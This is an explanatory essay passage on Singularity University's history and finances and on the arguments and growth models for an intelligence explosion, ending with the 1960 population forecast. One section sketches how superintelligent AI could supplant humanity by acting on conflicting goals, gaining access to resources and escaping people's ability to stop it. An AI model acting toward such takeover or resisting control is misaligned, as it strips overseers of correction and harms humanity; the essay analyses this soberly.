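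Boenig-Liptsin had been one of the first 40 students. Popular Science describes Margo Liptsin, a Harvard doctoral student in the history of science, presenting the house-printing project in 2009. Lifeboat Foundation's *Margarita Liptsin* gives the same field and university and says she graduated from Singularity University that year. *Margarita Boenig-Liptsin*, a profile from the research institute Paris IAS, gives her nickname as Margo and lists her Harvard doctorate and the chapter on the school.

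Her experience makes the chapter more valuable because she had sat through the lectures and knew what a team project involved. But the school had also selected her, trained her and given her a place in its alumni network, so the research did not come entirely from outside. Her direct knowledge was of the first summer programme, which was quite different from the company's present courses for executives.

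Singularity University's main course is now a five-day program for 120 executives, founders and policymakers. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* lists the next one for May 2027.

| | Summer programme, 2009 | Executive week, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nine weeks | Five days |
| Fee | $25,000, with scholarships for 25 students | $15,900, excluding travel and hotel |
| Places | 40 | 120 |
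| Participants | Graduate students and entrepreneurs | Senior executives, founders and policymakers |
| Final task | A venture to help a billion people in ten years | A plan to use back at work on Monday |

The price per day has risen nearly eightfold, before adjusting for inflation. The sample timetable from the most recent week lists 25 sessions, five of them mainly about AI. Participants learn how AI works and how to deploy it, follow its development from generative tools to autonomous systems, and build a small AI to see where the result differs from what they intended. They also discuss how teams can use AI together and what it will do to jobs. Only one session, "Transcending Human Biology", mentions merging minds with machines, and it also covers longer lifespans. No session description mentions superintelligence, self-improving machines or AI taking control. The descriptions are too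 short to cover everything speakers say, but they show what the company thinks executives will pay for.

The school has therefore taught the first of the Singularity thesis's six claims, that progress accelerates, from the beginning. It has taught inevitability in Ismail's mild form, that the technologies are probably coming and people should prepare for them. Merging takes up part of one session, and self-improvement is not on the timetable. The school treats supplanting as a problem for particular jobs, in a session where participants learn to judge which roles are vulnerable and to redesign work around a person paired with an AI.

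Socrates (2018), in *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential*, noticed the same emphasis and complained that the school treated "disrupt", "innovate" and above all "exponential" as sacred words. Socrates is the pen name of Nikola Danaylov, who took the Singularity seriously and runs a blog and podcast about it. By 2018 the company had adopted "Be Exponential" as its official purpose.

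There is a commercial reason for this choice. Unlike a prediction that humans will merge with machines in 2045, the claim that technology is about to upset the insurance business gives the head of an insurance company a lot to do now and a reason to send her colleagues on the course.

### Money and conduct

Singularity University began as a nonprofit. In 2012 it started converting to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. The new company, Singularity Education Group, took over the university's name in 2013.

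The short classes were visible as a source of profit from the start. Techdirt's *Singularity University Finally Launches; Trying To Tackle Big Problems* (2009) pointed out that the planned three-day and ten-day classes resembled executive education, which tends to earn universities a lot of money. A full executive week at today's list price would bring in about $1.9 million before discounts and costs, more than the $1.5 million a year that Google used to give.

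In February 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported the end of the grant in an article about the company's troubles. The article also covered an allegation of sexual misconduct by a teacher towards a student, allegations of theft and discrimination, and faculty frustration with the company's focus on profit.

The chief executive replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He wrote that the company had already decided to postpone and redesign its summer programme, by then renamed the Global Solutions Program. He said Google reduced its support for the programme because of that decision, but kept funding another of the company's projects for start-ups. He also denied that 14 employees had left because of the loss of Google's money, writing that they had no work to do while the programme was suspended.

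The dispute is about the causes and order of events. Nail conceded that Google had cut its funding for the summer programme and that 14 people had lost their jobs. If he was right about the order, Google did not abandon a healthy programme. But Singularity University had still suspended the programme that Ismail once called its heart, while its executive courses continued.

Nail's reply to the misconduct allegations was more general. He said that many of them concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who had since left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the company's employment practices compliant. An audit can establish that an employer has proper procedures, but it can't show whether a particular incident took place. The conversion from a nonprofit is also a limited defence, because Nail had led the organisation since about 2011, before it converted. None of this proves the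 allegations.

Investors including Boeing put $32 million into the company in 2018. The following year it bought the technology news site Futurism, moved its headquarters from the NASA site to Santa Clara and added licensed partners in Brazil and Australia. But in November 2019, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019), Nail resigned and the company prepared to cut jobs, about 60 of them according to a person familiar with the plans. Many of the employees heard the news at a company summit in Athens. Nail has since returned as a teacher and leads the session on AI and jobs in the executive week.

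The best-known scandal involved Abundance360, an invitation-only programme for people interested in exponential technologies and longer life. Diamandis founded it in 2013, and it is now part of Singularity University. In February 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that a mostly maskless Abundance360 event in Santa Monica, held despite a local stay-at-home order, had spread Covid-19 among attendees. In a second article, the magazine reported that Diamandis had then offered them treatments that a Stanford professor of law and medicine called "quackery".

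Of all these episodes, the outbreak reflects most directly on what the company teaches. Diamandis sells advice on medicine and exponential growth, and an early epidemic is one of the clearest examples of such growth that most people will ever see. Knowing the mathematics evidently did not stop the organisers from taking the risk.

### What the company sells now

Aaron Vaccaro has been president since 2023. Besides the executive week, the company has sold online courses since August 2025, starting at $449. The first is a 15-hour introduction to exponential thinking, taught by Diamandis. When announcing the courses, Singularity University (2025) claimed to have "inspired" more than 200,000 leaders in over 100 countries. On its page about the executive week, it gives a more concrete figure of 15,000 people educated through that programme, and says that 92% of attendees reported a positive effect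 on their personal or professional development. These reports may be biased, because people who have spent $15,900 and a week of their time have some reason to feel that it was worthwhile.

The company's South African partner runs one of its larger events. The 2025 summit in Johannesburg drew more than 1,100 people in person and 1,000 online. The speaker Aaron Frank urged leaders there to see AI as an amplifier of human ability rather than a competitor. Mail & Guardian's *Global thought leaders converge for Singularity Summit in Sandton* (2025) summarises his argument that AI handles complexity on a large scale, which frees people for creative work and problem-solving. Frank also teaches the opening session of the executive week in California.

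The next summit took place on 21 and 22 October 2026, with more than 1,500 delegates. Mic Mann, who runs the South African partner with Shayne Mann, said beforehand that business leaders had stopped asking whether AI would affect them and now wanted to know where to invest and how to put it into practice (Mail & Guardian, *Singularity Summit South Africa 2026 unveils full programme*, 2026). In an account of the event published by Mail & Guardian (2026), an organiser advised delegates: "Choose a problem. Put AI to work." The organiser suggested that they take one workflow, measure how it performs now and see what improves.

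Some speakers described systems that do more than wait for instructions. Maureen Costello of Google showed AI coordinating work, Felix Cheung of China's Bairong Group discussed managing "digital workers", and others described an emerging "machine economy". These systems are agents, but the assumption at the summit was still that a person sets the goal and manages the worker. According to the thesis, this arrangement will break down, and the organiser's account gives no reason to expect either outcome. The organiser does advise delegates to question what the tools produce and to decide where human responsibility lies.

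The South African partner also relaunched its executive programme in June 2026 as a year-long course on adopting AI, with one full-day session each quarter. Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership* says the programme changed because companies everywhere are experimenting with AI but few have put it to much practical use. That is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology than to the runaway change the name "Singularity" stands for. Selling the course gives the partner a motive to stress the gap between experiment and practical use, but it would struggle to find buyers among companies that had already closed that gap.

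### How the school spread the idea

Singularity University spread Kurzweil's vocabulary further than his argument. It did much of this in its first weeks, before it had taught anyone. In the Financial Times, Gelles (2009) reported that Google and NASA were supporting a school to prepare scientists for machines smarter than people. He took their support as a sign that Kurzweil's views were gaining mainstream acceptance.

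NASA's part was smaller than this implies. Its announcement (NASA, 2009) had listed Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as a founder of the school. The agency later clarified that Worden had hosted the founding conference and that he and his colleagues had offered advice, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it. Leasing space to the school did not necessarily mean that NASA shared its beliefs. Google's money was a stronger endorsement, but a company might sponsor a summer school simply to meet 40 talented students.

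Experts disagreed sharply about Kurzweil at the time. *The School of Future Knocks* (Gibson, 2009) reported both Bill Gates's praise for his predictions about AI and Douglas Hofstadter's comparison of his ideas to dog excrement. The blog Soft Machines complained that most of the worldwide coverage was uncritical. It argued that even the Financial Times misrepresented the opposition by mentioning only critics who considered the Singularity dangerous, when most considered it "completely misguided". Readers could easily have concluded that experts disagreed only about whether the Singularity would be good or bad.

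Later admirers of the school often didn't mention the Singularity. In the Fortune article *When the professor works at Google*, Brown (2013) suggested that the school might be the future of higher education and had lessons for any business in a fast-changing world. He described its aim as using disruptive technologies to benefit a billion people within a decade. A reader could accept all of this without expecting AI to become more than a tool.

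The idea also spread through personal contact among influential people, as Kurzweil had intended when he told Popular Science that the school was a way to reach important figures in key industries. Adiri first read *The Singularity Is Near* when Peres, the president he advised, gave him a copy, and he later ran the school's alumni network. An executive might now come across the idea in a newspaper, at a summit and in a strategy meeting led by a former student, though all three sources might have drawn it from the same book.

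Singularity University's income depends on leaders believing that technology is about to transform their industries, so they should discount its assurances that such change is coming. Its repeated financial trouble also counts a little against its claim to teach foresight. But a lost grant, an allegation against a teacher and a reckless event in Santa Monica don't affect whether machines can exceed human intelligence or design their own successors. The school taught people to expect rapid change and to profit from it, and that advice could be good or bad whether or not AI ever becomes more than a tool.

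## The theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion

Someone can accept what Singularity University teaches about accelerating progress and still doubt that machines will ever design their own successors. The case for an intelligence explosion rests mainly on I. J. Good's 1965 argument. Philosophers have since made its steps explicit, and economists have expressed its most doubtful assumption as a number they can try to estimate.

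### Good's five steps

In effect, Good argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of its successor, and of every machine after that.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing step. If people built the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. A better designer can produce something more intelligent than that, and therefore more intelligent than itself.

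Another gap in Good's argument is that it compares the machine with individual people, whereas large teams build advanced AI systems. A machine cleverer than each member of a team might still be worse at designing AI than the whole team. Running many copies of the machine would help. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that a company with enough computing power to train a leading AI system can then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

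Step 5 also has to meet Yudkowsky's condition that the improvements don't die out. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into stages. In his paper, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

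1. People will create AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

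Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. An opponent could answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck. The objection that a machine would only seem to think doesn't work, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

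Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. Machine learning probably leads to AI+, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. Brain simulation does not lead to AI+ by itself, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

The third premise, Good's explosion, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. The thesis therefore has to hold only for a few dozen generations, and Chalmers allows for such a restriction.

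Intelligence is hard to measure in percentages, though. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that lets a system create others with more of the same ability, and other important abilities that rise with it. This largely answers Riemer and Peter's objection that humans and machines don't fit on one scale. But it leaves open whether a system that keeps getting better at programming would also get better at science or diplomacy.

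Chalmers's defeaters include wars and other disasters, shortages of energy or money, loss of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, because their designers made them reluctant or because they judged that successors would harm their interests. He considers reluctance and prevention the most likely defeaters. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not attempt it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build such systems first. Vinge made the same argument from competition, and one group's opinion does little to confirm it. Since Chalmers allows for defeaters at every stage, he does not conclude that superintelligence is inevitable.

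### A model of accelerating software

In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had described the first round of self-improvement. He proposed to teach a machine its own construction and then ask it for a "far more economical and larger machine". In today's terms, a more economical machine gets more work out of the same computing power, and a larger one has more computing power. Researchers at Forethought and at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have asked whether efficiency gains alone, with no additional chips, would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

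Their models share a simple core. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let R be the cumulative research effort that has gone into software. In suitable units, A equals R raised to the power r. The exponent r is the returns to research. Each time R doubles, A doubles r times.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as organisations can add researchers. Once AI does all of it, research effort at any moment is proportional to A, so better software produces more research. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

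1. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. R starts each round 2^(1/r) times larger than it started the previous one, so the round also requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research.
3. AI now does research twice as fast, because A has doubled.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

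| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 ... | About 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 ... | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 ... | About 1,000 years |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months, or 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707). This is hyperbolic growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls a "fizzle".

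An explosion can happen even as research gets harder. At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime. Epoch AI's fuller equation accounts for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Duplication makes the doubling times change more slowly, but the dividing line stays at r = 1.

AI could also take over all AI research without causing an explosion, as the last row of the table shows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise distinguishes fully automated research from acceleration that sustains itself without more people or computing power.

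No real system follows the first row to infinity, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much. As software approaches that limit, r must fall to zero. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before progress stops. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows where the limit is. If r stays above 1 for part of the way, the model predicts a burst of progress that later slows.

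A fizzle could also be dramatic if it began fast enough. In Eth and Davidson's example, r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r while people still do the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If both have grown steadily, r is roughly the first rate divided by the second. Eth and Davidson, for example, estimate that algorithms of all kinds typically improve by 28% a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. Eth and Davidson distrust this figure because jobs and degrees are a crude measure of research on algorithms.

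Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets a new estimate beside earlier ones, including two by Ho and Whitfill. The main figures are:

| What the estimate covers | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
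| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI software, judged from several fields | Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Mainly the cost of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The chess figure rests on the best data, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish record the tests they run and how much each change improves its play. For computer vision, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. The vision data also concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run one. But chess programs are a narrow kind of software, so better data about them may be a poor guide to AI research.

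Most of these ranges include values above and below 1. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models and Eth and Davidson's range of 1–4 have no values below 1, and Eth and Davidson's drops to 0.5–2 once they allow for fixed hardware. The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out an explosion once AI does the research. Software looks more favourable to an explosion than research in general. For the whole US economy, Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 and obtained 0.25 when it repeated the calculation.

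### Thorstad on running out of ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast enough, and gives five reasons:

- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
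- Resources and physical laws set limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

To explain the second reason, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research also fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law continued over that period only because companies vastly increased their spending.

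However, the model already accounts for declining research productivity, which prevents an explosion only if it is steep enough to push r below 1. Chips are a poor example for Thorstad's purpose. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Davidson that r for computing hardware has historically been about 7, though they think it may be too high. Chip research became much less productive, but each doubling of cumulative effort still produced several doublings of performance.

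Thorstad's fifth reason depends partly on the choice of scale. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so steady gains in rating multiply the odds of winning. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much, and one rated 800 points above about a hundred times as much. This is Chalmers's problem of rescaling, and it is a difficulty both for those who claim exponential growth in intelligence and for those who deny it.

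Thorstad is more convincing about how long the growth must last. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

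Thorstad makes a similar complaint about *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort spent on improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad accepts that some of the improvements Bostrom describes are plausible, such as training on more data, but sees no reason why they should continue. He recalls a 1960 model of world population in which hyperbolic growth led to an infinite number of people by 2026, though actual growth slowed.

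The same doubt applies to estimates of r, which come from years when researchers were still making relatively early discoveries. But Thorstad can't show that the slowdown would come soon. He suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best possible, since people have worked on them for a long time. That is weak evidence, because for most important problems nobody has proved how fast an algorithm could be.

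### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

AI researcher François Chollet disputed an earlier step of the argument in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Much of what we call human intelligence is held in our civilisation, he says, and our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do. If so, a machine with a better brain would not automatically be a better designer.

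Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, he argues that this typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His example is science, where researchers use their discoveries to make further discoveries but, he argues, progress is not exponential.

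Yudkowsky answered Chollet within two weeks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The reply is effective against the claim that brains hardly matter, since a chimpanzee brought up in a human family does not learn algebra. But Yudkowsky also wrote that the civilisation of 2017 would look magical to people in 1517. That comparison supports Chollet, because knowledge, tools and institutions changed enormously in those 500 years while human brains barely changed.

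Modern AI systems inherit much of human culture because they learn from human writing, and many copies working together could add to it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts division of labour among specialised AI systems as a form of self-improvement, alongside better code and better data. Chollet is right that intelligence depends on more than a brain, but a large population of AI systems doing research could supply some of the other things it depends on.

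Yudkowsky's other example was the game of Go, which AI had recently mastered very quickly. A program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer. AI research is less self-contained, because researchers have to train systems to find out whether an idea works. For AI research, Chollet's general point about bottlenecks becomes a question of whether researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments.

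### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The simple model assumes that more AI researchers always produce proportionately more research. But if they share a fixed stock of chips, they may have to wait for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power limits research output however many AI researchers there are.

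Whitfill and Wu studied how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff towards computing between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Their basic calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between staff and computing of 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion. They then allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, which makes each realistic experiment more expensive. The elasticity fell to about zero, which would make an explosion very unlikely.

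The data are too weak to decide between these results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

In a middle case, limited computing power slows research without capping it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research output by only 26%. An explosion would require r to exceed 3, and most published ranges stop below that. The essay concludes that returns to AI labour alone are probably too low,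 and proposes experiments that randomly vary researchers' computing budgets.

Eth and Davidson had already lowered their estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. They still think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better planning could prevent many failed runs.

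Better algorithms let researchers run a given experiment with less compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that they also make the most advanced systems more powerful, so testing ideas near the frontier requires more demanding experiments, which offsets some of the gain. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small systems.

Training also takes time, often months for the largest systems. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut the time to a third and still have ten times as much effective computing power. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such delays in its model, where the start of an explosion depends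 on whether the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research, not on AI reaching a particular level of intelligence.

Tadepalli's model covers a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the work without limit and people did the rest at their old pace, research could become at most ten times faster. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining tasks and become cheaper to run, both at a fast enough rate. AI never takes over every task in this model, but the human share can shrink so fast that it stops holding research back.

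Each requirement has a threshold of 1. For the spread of AI to new tasks, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends on how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07 (see the table above). Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so a small error in either figure could move the estimate across the threshold. In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, both requirements were met in 49% of cases.

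Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute over that bottleneck. The most useful input to measure is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

These studies mostly examine whether improvements in software alone could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. That condition is stricter than reality, since AI companies keep buying chips and AI could help design better ones. Epoch AI considers accelerating growth much easier to achieve when software and hardware improve together. If software improvements alone were not enough, an explosion could still come through slower feedback loops in which AI leads to more or better chips.

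### From superintelligence to supplanting or merging

If every step of the argument held, it would establish that superintelligence will exist. The Singularity thesis goes further, because it predicts what superintelligence will do to humanity. For AI to supplant people, at least three more things would have to be true:

- Its goals, or the goals of the people who control it, would have to conflict with humanity keeping its place.
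- It would need enough access to money, machines or institutions to act on those goals.
- People would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it.

None of these follows from intelligence alone. Chalmers writes that events in a world with AI++ may depend largely on what the AI++ values, and that designers may be able to influence this by shaping the values of earlier systems. He also considers AI that answers questions or carries out tasks but has no goals of its own. He doubts that the world would stop there for long, because someone would probably build more independent systems. That prediction is about what people will choose to build and does not depend on the growth model.

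A fast explosion would make the third condition more likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that AI abilities could improve faster than safety research and leave society no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Speed would make a system harder to control, but it would not give the system a reason to resist control.

The claim that humans will merge with AI requires other premises. Brain technology would have to work, people would have to want it, and merged minds would have to keep pace with separate machines. Chalmers doubts that any mind with a biological core could keep pace, because living tissue is slow and the brain's structure may limit how far it can improve. He expects such enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion. After that, people would have to abandon their biological brains entirely, or new machines would overtake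 them.

Eth and Davidson think that AI software might double every few days or faster during an intelligence explosion. Surgeons could not replace implants at anything like that rate, so an explosion would widen the gap in Kurzweil's timetable between human-level AI and the merger.

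## Long-run data on accelerating progress

Kurzweil argues that technology has always accelerated and will therefore continue to do so, whereas models of an intelligence explosion describe a future in which AI does the research. Historical data can show whether technology has always accelerated, and what kind of growth took place.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applies the law to every evolutionary process, whether biological or technological. His reasoning runs as follows:

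1. Each stage of progress supplies better methods for creating the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth also rises.
3. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit. A new method then replaces it, and growth continues.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, it brings 20 years of progress. The second brings 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But progress in general has no agreed unit, so the doubling is an assumption, and this calculation is not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from Kurzweil's two main data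 sets, a series of computer prices and a chart of milestones since the origin of life.

### Computation per dollar

For the first data set, Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, exponential growth forms a straight line. Kurzweil's data curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

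The economist William Nordhaus compiled a similar series. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, or roughly by half each year. He thought that chips might have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but that better software and computers working in parallel had compensated.

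Followers of Kurzweil have continued to update his chart. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post that its author later extended to 2016, gives a doubling time of one year for the previous three decades. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk at Stanford, the speaker still described the line as "slightly upticking". Epoch AI compared 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found slower progress, with computation per dollar doubling about every two and a half years. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Kurzweil's chart follows the best machine of each period, whatever its type.

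The record strongly supports exponential growth in computing over more than a century. It gives much weaker support to the second step of the law, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. A fall in the doubling time from three years to two and then to one fits that step well. A doubling time that then stays at one year for decades does not fit it, and an increase to two and a half years contradicts it.

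### Why only hyperbolic growth has a singularity

Suppose two quantities both start at 1. The first grows exponentially and doubles every eight years, so it reaches 2 after 8 years, 4 after 16 and 8 after 24. It eventually becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

The second grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Starting from 1, it reaches 2 after 8 years, 4 after 12, 8 after 14 and 16 after 15. Infinitely many further doublings fit into the sixteenth year, so the formula, 16 ÷ (16 − t), has a singularity at t = 16, where it has no finite value.

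Exponential growth never reaches a point where it becomes infinite, and neither does the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil saw in his chart, where the growth rate itself rises but stays finite. Kurzweil acknowledges this in his essay, where he describes the Singularity as the stage at which growth is so steep that it looks infinite to people with unaided brains. Nobody can read the date of that stage off the curve. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made the same point about the "knee", where an exponential curve seems to turn upwards. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he drew one curve at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from year 70 to year 7.

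### The population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known hyperbolic forecast in the journal *Science* in 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the exact day was evidently a joke, since the fit left a margin of 5.5 years either way. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. The three researchers calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

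For 1960, the divisor is 66.87^0.99, or about 64.1, which gives 2.8 billion people. For the start of 2025, it is about 1.86, which gives 96 billion.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For more than three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the formula's prediction in the 1990s, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to about 2000.

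The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. The formula gives annual population growth of 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 53% at the start of 2025. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people who can communicate act as a team against nature, so a larger population solves more problems and grows faster. For most of history this was roughly right. More people had more ideas about growing food, and more food allowed more children to survive. Over the last century or so, people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer made the population grow faster, so the doubling time stopped getting shorter.

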